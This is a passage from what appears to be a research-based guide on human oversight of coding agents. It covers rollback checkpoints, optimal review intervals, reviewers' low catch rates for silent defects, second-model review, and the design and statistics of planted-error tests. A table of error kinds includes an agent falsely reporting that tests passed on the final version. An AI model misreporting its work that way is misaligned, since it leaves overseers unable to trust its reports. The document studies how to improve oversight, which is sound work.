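### What a rollback restores

Many tools save states without stopping for a review. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* mentions coding tools that create checkpoints in Git so that users can undo changes. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 systems and found that some restore the agent's progress and memory, some the files, and some the whole machine.

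If a rollback restores only the files, the agent may continue as if the undone changes were still in place. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, therefore saves the agent's history and tool settings as well as its environment, and checks the restored state before the agent acts. Replaying the agent's commands is less reliable, because a command that uses the internet may give a different result the second time.

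Restoring a saved state can't undo an order that the agent has already sent to the exchange. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback to include compensating actions, such as cancelling that order. If nothing can compensate for an action, the checkpoint has to come before it.

A full rollback also erases the agent's memory of why its attempt failed, so the agent may try the same thing again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate memory of what went wrong. A developer can do the same by adding a sentence about the mistake to the agent's instructions.

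### What should trigger a checkpoint

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Every hour | Limits how long an error can grow, and can reveal that the agent is stuck | May stop the agent halfway through a change, when tests fail for no important reason |
| Size of change | Every 200 lines | Keeps each diff short enough to read | Lets a three-line change to the commission through |
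| Risk | Before any change to the orders database | Directs attention to the most harmful mistakes | Someone has to know in advance what is risky |
| The agent's request | When the agent is unsure of its approach | Uses what the agent has noticed about its own work | An overconfident agent doesn't ask |

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* combines scheduled reviews with reviews that the agent requests, although the reviewer is another model rather than a person. The agent can request a review when it recognises a failure, while scheduled reviews can catch it repeating unproductive steps without noticing. For risky actions, the checkpoint shouldn't depend on the agent. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose declaring human checkpoints in a specification that software outside the agent enforces.

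### How far apart checkpoints should be

Let T be the number of hours between reviews, c the hours each review takes, and e the number of errors the agent makes per hour. For each hour of the agent's work, reviews take c/T hours. If every review catches every error, an error is on average half an interval old when the developer finds it, so the agent loses eT/2 hours of work built on errors. The total is

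c/T + eT/2,

which is lowest when the two parts are equal, at T = √(2c/e).

If a review takes 6 minutes (c = 0.1) and the agent makes one error every five hours (e = 0.2), the best interval is one hour. Reviews and lost work then each take 6 minutes per hour of work, for a total of 12 minutes. Reviewing every half hour or every two hours raises the total to only 15 minutes. The developer can therefore move a checkpoint to the nearest natural boundary without losing much time.

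J. W. Young published the formula in 1974 for computers that crash, according to Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, while an agent's error spoils the work that comes after it, but the average loss is half an interval in both cases.

This result assumes that the agent can resume from just before its error, so software has to save states much more often than the developer reviews them. Aupy and colleagues find that this is worthwhile when saving takes much less time than checking, as when saving is a Git commit and checking needs a person. If the only saved state is the one from the last approval, the agent loses all its work since then. The best interval is then about √(c/e), or 42 minutes in this example, and the total rises to 17 minutes an hour.

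Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived this second version for AI agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. They correctly predicted that the total computing used would be lowest with a check every 4 steps when each check took little computing, every 8 when it took a moderate amount, and every 16 when it took a lot. But they counted only computing, and their checker was a program that never missed an error. They also found that error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, which is a reason to put more checkpoints around the hard parts of a job.

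The value of c should include only the fixed part of a review, such as returning to the session, recalling the job and starting the program. Reading time grows with the amount of new code however the developer divides it up, so it doesn't affect the best spacing. At Kemerer and Paulk's limit of 200 lines an hour, a developer can read 20 lines in 6 minutes. If reviews had no fixed part, the shortest possible interval would be best.

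The formula also treats an hour of the agent's work as equal to an hour of the developer's. If losing an hour of the agent's work matters only as much as losing 6 minutes of the developer's time, the best interval in the example is about 3 hours and 10 minutes.

### How often people catch silent defects

The least realistic assumption is that a review catches every error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the checks that participants had to run before submitting it, and in the last two, it passed those checks but contained a silent defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

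People resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39 percent). Confidence ratings were a poor way to spot the misses. All 43 misses had a rating, and 34 of them (79 percent) were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

Most of those who missed a defect had done some checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

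| Stage | Attempts, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, nor did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero and wasn't. Many people never tried such a test, and five saw evidence of a defect without realising what it meant.

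A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These results come from just 12 and six people. Before any visible failure in the round, people caught 39 percent of silent defects, and afterward they caught 40 percent, so there was no overall benefit. (The second percentage implies 14 defects, one more than the two groups add up to.)

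Seeing their results seems to have helped participants more. They saw these after the first three tasks, and their success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, though practice may explain some of the increase. Participants checked as often in both rounds, but their checks in the second were more likely to expose the defect.

These were small tasks with planted defects, and several participants didn't treat them as important. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, but they would also have much more code to check.

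### Why reviewing more often may not help

Suppose each review catches 39 percent of the errors present, and that a miss at one review has no bearing on the next. An error is half an interval old at its first review, and each miss adds a whole interval. With a catch rate of p, the average number of misses is (1 − p)/p, or about 1.6 here, so an error spoils about 2.1 intervals of work. The best spacing becomes

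T = √(2c/e) × √(p/(2 − p)),

which is about half an hour.

But the reason someone missed an error often still applies half an hour later. Someone who doesn't think of refunds at the first checkpoint probably won't think of them at the second. They may be even less likely to catch the error if the second review shows only new changes, because the faulty lines are no longer on the screen.

The results for individual tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* also suggest that misses aren't independent. People resolved 8 percent of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75 percent in the easiest, with about 12 attempts at each. If half of an agent's errors were as hard to catch as the first group and half were as easy as the second, a single review would catch about 41 percent on average. If every error had that same chance of being caught, four independent reviews would miss 12 percent of them. With the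 mixture, four reviews would miss about 36 percent, because reviewers would usually miss the hard errors all four times.

In the extreme case, a reviewer always catches the same 39 percent of errors and never catches the rest. Frequent reviews then help with fewer errors, and the best spacing rises to about 1.6 hours:

| Assumption, with c = 0.1 and e = 0.2 | Best interval | Reviews and lost work, per hour |
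|---|---|---|
| Each review catches every error | 60 min | 12 min |
| Each review catches 39%, independently | 30 min | 24 min |
| The reviewer always catches the same 39% | 96 min | 7.5 min, plus the harm from the other 61% |

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between the last two rows, so halving the interval is a doubtful way to fix a low catch rate, and a different kind of check may help more.

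### Tests that the reviewer writes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who checked a risk specific to the task fixed the defect in 26 of 40 attempts, compared with 2 of the other 31. Better programmers may have chosen better checks and also read code better, so this doesn't prove that the targeted checks made the difference. Still, it gives reviewers a good reason to write down a few cases and the results they expect before looking at the agent's work. For the order fix, one case could be cancelling a partly filled order. To write down the expected result, the reviewer has to decide what commission the customer owes.

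Some participants asked the agent to write the tests instead. This takes less effort, but an agent that has misunderstood a rule is likely to repeat the mistake in its test. As a compromise, the agent can propose test cases and the person can decide whether the expected results are right. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) tested TiCoder, an assistant that uses tests in this way to clarify what the user wants and discard unsuitable code. People reported significantly less mental load when judging code with it. This supports the claim that tests save effort, but it doesn't show that people catch more silent defects.

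### Smaller changes and a better order

Developers are often advised to keep pull requests small. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of one large software company, developers described the size and number of AI-assisted pull requests as a burden on reviewers. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research in which reviews of larger pull requests were less effective.

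*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports an experiment in which 28 developers reviewed either one large change or the same work split into coherent parts. Splitting led to fewer wrongly reported issues but didn't change how many defects people found. As with merge rates, the link between size and poor reviews may partly reflect harder tasks. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Small changes are also easier to undo. Steinberger, a developer whose practices *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* analyses, avoids giving agents several large jobs at once because it is then hard to separate the commits and reset one.

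The order of the files matters because reviewers pay less attention as they go. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina, 2023) found that people reviewing code for the IntelliJ IDEA editor commented more on files nearer the top of the list. Review tools usually sort files alphabetically, so a file called "withdrawals" may get less attention than one called "about".

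A risk-ordered diff puts the files most likely to need attention first. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes an evaluation in which 29 expert reviewers saw files in an order chosen by software. They made 23 percent more comments than with the usual order, and their recall of the files that needed attention rose by 8 percent. This is a small gain, and reviewers who find the right file must still find the defect in it.

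The gain also depends on the ranking. Bagirov and colleagues found that putting the largest changes first worked better than listing them alphabetically. In the order fix, though, ranking by size could put a long, harmless change to the tests above three lines that alter what customers pay. Ranking by consequence would put those three lines first, but any change the software wrongly rates as safe would end up at the bottom, where people look least.

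### Thorough checks of a few results

A team that can't read everything closely can thoroughly check a random sample of results. This is a weak way to catch individual errors. In the earlier illustration of review by summary, the reviewer accepted 87 results, of which 11 were faulty. A random sample of ten of those 87 would contain 1.3 faulty results on average and would have a 24 percent chance of containing none.

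Random checks are more useful for finding out how much the ordinary review misses. If thorough checks of 40 accepted results find faults in eight, the best estimate is that 20 percent of accepted work is faulty, though the true share could plausibly be from 9 to 36 percent. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks results that look suspicious will overestimate the problem. Random checks can also reveal kinds of error that nobody expected. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors can't do this, because they measure only how well people detect the kinds someone thought to plant.

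Targeted checks are better than random ones for catching errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having a model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review drafts containing figures from company accounts. When the model could look up only one line, it chose the faulty line 32 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a random choice. When the researchers told it that 3 percent of drafts were faulty, although 30 percent were, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. The test isn't direct evidence about people. But if trust affects people in a similar way, a team should set the number of thorough checks in advance, so that reviewers don't do fewer after a run of good results.

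### What a second model catches

A second model can review every change, but the main concern is that it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family share blind spots, and that a reviewer that sees only the code can't compare it with what the user wanted.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. GPT-5.4 also did about as well without the original requirements as with them, which doesn't support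 the second part of the argument. Song worked alone and couldn't fully verify the records of Claude's reviews.

A second model that edits the code can also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 revised each other's programs. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 working ones, while GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13. It may therefore be safer to have the second model report problems without editing the code, or at least to rerun the tests automatically after its edits.

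Automated review has shown little sign so far of easing the load on teams. In the *Level Up!* survey of 2,590 respondents, those who used AI review didn't find it easier to keep up with the number of pull requests. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in which agents' involvement was sometimes associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

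### How automated comments affect the reviewer

Automated comments can also narrow what people look for. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared 72 reviews in which 29 developers checked programs with planted issues. The developers started with no review, a ChatGPT review, or a prepared review listing every planted issue.

| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
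| Issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who were given ChatGPT's review of the code reported more issues than developers who started from nothing. However, they didn't find more of the issues planted in the code, which were generally more serious than the others. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. As a group, they therefore covered less of the code, and they didn't save time.

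ChatGPT's reviews contained an average of 42 percent of the planted issues, so the developers who received them added little of their own. If a person who finds 50 percent and a model that finds 42 percent work separately, and their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.50 × 0.58, or 71 percent. The figure would be lower if both tend to miss the same issues, but there was clearly room to improve on 50 percent.

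The paper suggests showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own comments. This would keep the model's comments from influencing the first reading, though the experiment didn't test this approach. The approach probably wouldn't save time, since the person would still have to read the code and then the model's comments.

Today's models find more errors than ChatGPT did in 2024, and the last column suggests that people use a complete review well. But warnings don't reliably stop people from accepting harmful changes. A better model could also narrow reviewers' attention further, because reviewers who have learned that the model's comments are usually right have less reason to look elsewhere.

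## Testing whether a design saves effort without hiding errors

Most trials of designs for supervising agents measured how people felt or how much they got done, and few counted the errors people missed. A team can test a design on its own work by planting known errors among correct results and comparing how many its reviewers catch with the old design and the new one. The trading company, for example, could use this test to help decide whether to replace full diffs with change summaries that link to the diff.

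### Why easier measures can mislead

A test like this takes work, so a team may prefer to ask its developers what they think, or to use figures that its software already collects. Each of these measures can look good while people miss errors:

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Preference | People who checked AI plans thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, but listing assumptions reduced over-reliance more |
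| Reported effort | In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the short description felt easiest and led people to approve the most harmful requests |
| Throughput | People completed 63 percent more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot, in a trial that didn't require them to review code |
| Approval counts | Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands they saw |
| Confidence | Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were usually highly confident when they missed a silent defect |

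Reviewers' confidence can also fail to reflect an improvement in their accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people checking court cases with and without an AI assistant. In 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24 to 34 percent, but it didn't significantly change confidence.

### Setting up the test

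The company could run its test in five steps:

1. Choose results from recent jobs, and have someone check them thoroughly to make sure they are correct.
2. Plant one error in some of the results and leave the rest alone.
3. Have every developer use both designs, in balanced order.
4. Require a decision to accept or reject each result, with a reason for each rejection. A rejection counts as a hit only if the reason matches the planted error.
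5. Record the review time, hit rate, false alarm rate and confidence, along with any errors that come to light later in results the team had thought were correct.

To balance the order, the company can divide the results into two sets of similar difficulty and the developers into four groups:

| Group | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full diffs, set A | Summaries, set B |
| 2 | Full diffs, set B | Summaries, set A |
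| 3 | Summaries, set A | Full diffs, set B |
| 4 | Summaries, set B | Full diffs, set A |

No reviewer sees the same result twice, and the easy results and tired reviewers are split between the two designs. Order can also affect judgement. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of judgements about skin lesions, found that the share of diseased images in one block still affected people's decisions in the next. Both sets should therefore contain the same share of errors.

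The choice of errors can decide the outcome. If the summary mentions every planted error, the summary will probably win. The company should also include errors that a summary could hide:

| Kind of error | Example in the order fix | How the summary might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | A customer who cancels part of an order pays the full commission | Shows it only if the agent lists the rule it used |
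| Omission | The fix covers orders cancelled online but not by phone | May hide it, since nothing in the text is wrong |
| Overreach | The agent also changes the fee for late payment | Should make it easier to see |
| False report | The agent ran the tests on an earlier version but reports that the final one passed | May hide it from readers who don't open the test output |

Omissions deserve particular attention in these tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may not miss the same errors as AI systems, but to catch an omission they also have to notice that something is absent.

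A test with only large errors would also make a design look safer than it is, because reviewers miss small errors more often. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29 percent of the ratings that were off by two points, 41 percent of those off by three and 55 percent of those off by four.

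The best errors to plant are ones that agents have actually made. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had 12 models review designs for computer hardware. The models missed 28 of 504 bugs that a model had introduced while writing the design, but only 9 of 504 that researchers had made by changing a single operator. The team should also check its answer key. Before the researchers corrected theirs, most of the models seemed to miss 30 to 50 percent of one group of bugs.

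### Weighing the time saved against the errors missed

In the earlier illustration, replacing the full diff with a summary lowered the hit rate from 80 to 45 percent and the false alarm rate from 10 to 5 percent. Part of this change could simply mean that people had become less willing to reject work. To separate willingness from ability, researchers use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

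d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who can't tell faulty work from correct work has a d′ of zero. Here it falls from 2.1 with the diff to 1.5 with the summary, so people have also become worse at telling the two apart.

The company still has to decide whether the time saved is worth the extra errors. *Counting the Bandages* proposes calculating a break-even cost:

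break-even cost = minutes saved per result / extra faulty results accepted per result.

The summary saves 7 minutes per result but lets through 7 more faults per 100 results, so it breaks even if the average missed fault wastes 7 / 0.07 = 100 minutes later. If the average is higher, the summary takes more time than it saves.

The paper applies the same calculation to an experiment with management consultants, on a task that researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes, and 84.5 percent of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it averaged 26.2 minutes, but only 60 percent were right. GPT-4 was therefore worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which is longer than the average time for the whole task without AI.

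### How many judgements a test needs

A small test can easily miss a large difference. Suppose the true hit rate is 40 percent with the old design and 55 percent with the new one. The company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, known as 80 percent power, using the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level. It needs about

7.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² = 170

independent judgements of faulty results with each design. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level, the brackets contain the random variation in the two hit rates, and 0.15 is the difference to detect. Because the difference is squared, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many judgements.

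Correct results don't count toward the 170. If one result in five is faulty, the developers have to review 850 results with each design. Reviewing the full diffs alone would take about 142 hours at 10 minutes each. If half are faulty, that falls to about 57 hours, but errors are then much more common than in everyday work.

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people judged 24 wrong answers with each interface. A test of that size would detect a rise from 40 to 55 percent less than one time in five. The observed difference would have to be about 28 points to reach significance, so a small study that finds a significant effect will often exaggerate it.

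### Showing that a design is no worse

A team that adopts a design to save time may only need to know that the hit rate hasn't fallen much. Finding no significant difference doesn't establish this, because a small study rarely finds one. When people catch 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, the new interface's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 percentage points lower to 28 points higher than the old one's.

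A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new design is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The team chooses the margin before the test, say 10 points. It then uses a one-sided 95 percent confidence limit to calculate how much worse the new design could plausibly be. The design passes if that limit is less than 10 points. A design that is 10 points worse would pass only 5 percent of the time.

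If the true hit rate is 60 percent with both designs, an 80 percent chance of passing requires about

6.18 × (2 × 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.10² = 297

judgements of faulty results per design. Suppose the company collects 300 for each and developers catch 180 faults with full diffs:

| Caught with summaries, of 300 | Difference | Could plausibly be as much as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | 1 point worse | 7.6 points worse | Passes |
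| 165 | 5 points worse | 11.6 points worse | Fails |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case. In the second case, the company can't conclude that summaries are worse than diffs, but it also can't rule out a loss of more than 10 points.

The break-even calculation can help set the margin. Over 100 results, the summary saves 700 minutes. If a missed fault wastes five hours, that saving offsets about 2.3 more missed faults. With 20 faulty results in 100, 2.3 more misses would lower the hit rate by about 12 points. If a missed fault wastes two days of work, the margin has to be much smaller and the test much larger. A margin of 5 points requires nearly 1,200 judgements per design.

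### Why repeated judgements count for less

These calculations assume that every judgement is independent, but one developer's judgements tend to resemble each other. Someone who never opens the test output will miss most false reports, so their tenth miss adds little new information. If each person makes m judgements with a design, the effective number is roughly

actual number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

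where ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgements by different people, and 1 if each person catches either every error or none.

Suppose the correlation between judgements by the same developer (ρ) is 0.1. If 20 developers each judge 15 faulty results with a design, their 300 judgements carry about as much information as 125 independent ones. If 60 developers each judge five, the 300 carry about as much as 214. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than giving the same people longer sessions. The loss of information is usually smaller when everyone uses both designs, because a careful developer is careful with both. Some loss remains because some people will adapt to the summary better than others.

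The same problem arises if the company reuses a few errors, because some are much harder to catch than others, as Dissanayake and colleagues found. A test with four errors and 100 reviewers would give precise hit rates for those four errors, but those rates would poorly predict how often reviewers catch a different error.

### Rare errors and familiar screens

People search less successfully for things they rarely find. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed this with 14 radiologists who had consented in writing. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' normal screening work. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. When six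 of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed only 12 percent.

In the later session, the radiologists also knew they were in an experiment, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a test in which half the results are faulty will probably overstate how many errors people catch at work. A comparison of two designs may still be fair if the extra alertness helps both equally. But if people skim summaries only when they expect no errors, the test will hide the summary's main weakness.

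Planted errors can also change how people judge the real work around them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 medical image labelers saw a mix of images, some with immediate feedback and some without. Cancerous cells always appeared in 20 percent of the images without feedback. When the researchers raised the share in the feedback images from 20 to 50 percent, labelers missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback too, but raised more false alarms.

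Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found much the same when they added images that always contained a target and told people about them. Hits and false alarms both rose compared with having two people view each image, without convincing evidence that people had become better at telling images with a target from those without. They cite earlier work in which the effect of a burst of frequent targets wore off within a few dozen images. A team therefore can't assume that an occasional training session will keep reviewers alert.

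Habituation, or getting used to something until you stop noticing it, is another reason for caution. A yellow warning may stand out on the first day and go unnoticed after three months. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* describes a faster decline, in which radar operators in the Second World War became worse at detecting targets within half an hour. An hour-long test can reveal that kind of fatigue, but not what happens once a screen has become routine.

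### Three months of overseeing an AI learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) is one of the few studies to follow people for months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. There were 2,493 interactions, far too many for the tutors to read.

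After six weeks, the tutors described the work as boring and tiring. They didn't know whether their comments had any effect, and at that point the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

| Change | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control, and the work became less monotonous |
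| Peer sharing | Let tutors show each other interesting conversations | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Welcome, but one tutor wanted it more often and in real time |
| Save for later | Let tutors mark conversations to return to | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student | Felt more direct, but students couldn't reply |
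| New instructions for the assistant | Applied the tutors' earlier comments, once | Made the purpose clearer, but tutors still doubted that later comments mattered |

The interface could make the work more varied and put tutors in touch with each other, but it couldn't make their comments matter if nobody acted on them, or settle what counted as good behaviour by the assistant. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that whoever runs the course has to set the standard for good behaviour. A planted-error test needs a standard too, because nobody can calculate a hit rate until the team has agreed on what an error is.

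The study is small, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. It measured how people experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. It doesn't test whether bored reviewers miss more errors, though it's reasonable to expect that they would.

The changes drew on an earlier project by some of the same researchers, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). In four co-design workshops, 12 people with grading experience tried overseeing an AI grader and then designed a better interface on paper. They had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or under 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found frustrating and inefficient. They later preferred to focus on answers where an error was likely or would do the most harm, such as failing a student unfairly.

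The researchers used the workshops and research on job design to draw up 12 points for designers to consider, including varied work, feedback, a clear role and contact with colleagues. Two groups deliberately left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that people wouldn't feel obliged to grade them all. A planted-error test that required a decision on every result would remove the feature being tested. If a design lets people skip results, the team should let them do so during the test and count every skipped result as accepted.

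### Testing in everyday work

If a design passes the first test, the company can roll it out gradually and keep measuring. Suppose the company has six development teams. Two teams, chosen at random, switch to summaries first, two more follow two months later, and the last two switch two months after that. The teams still using diffs provide a comparison. Without them, the company might credit the summaries with an improvement that came from a better agent. Comparing each team's first weeks with its later months can also reveal habituation.

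The company can plant errors rarely, as Evans and colleagues did. Developers agree to this beforehand but don't know which results contain planted errors. Software keeps every planted change out of the real code, whatever the reviewer decides. If a developer rejects a planted change, the software immediately identifies it as planted, so nobody spends time fixing it. Managers should use the test results to judge the design, not individual developers, or people may review more carefully just for the test.

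A test takes a long time when planted errors are rare. If 30 developers each review 40 results a week and one result in 100 has a planted error, the company gets 12 judgements of planted errors a week. After six months it has about 312, or 156 per design if both are used equally. That is slightly fewer than it needs to detect a rise from 40 to 55 percent, even before correcting for repeated judgements.

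The company should also audit a random sample of accepted work from both designs to estimate how many real errors get through. The auditor shouldn't know which design the reviewer used. If the company later wants to skip review for some kind of job, *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for how many checks it needs first. To be 95 percent confident that no more than a share q of results are faulty, the company needs about 3/q thorough checks in a row without finding a fault. For a limit of 1 percent, that means about 300 jobs of the same kind.

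Before starting the rollout, the company should decide what would make it stop. For example, it could check the results after 50 planted errors with each design and return to full diffs if developers have caught at least ten fewer with summaries. Assuming independent judgements, this rule would wrongly stop the rollout about 3 percent of the time if the true hit rate were 60 percent with both designs, and would stop it about 88 percent of the time if summaries had lowered that rate to 30 percent. Checking every week and stopping at the first bad result would make a false alarm more likely, because each extra check adds another chance of a bad result by luck. The company can also list faults that would stop the rollout on their own, such as charging customers the wrong commission.
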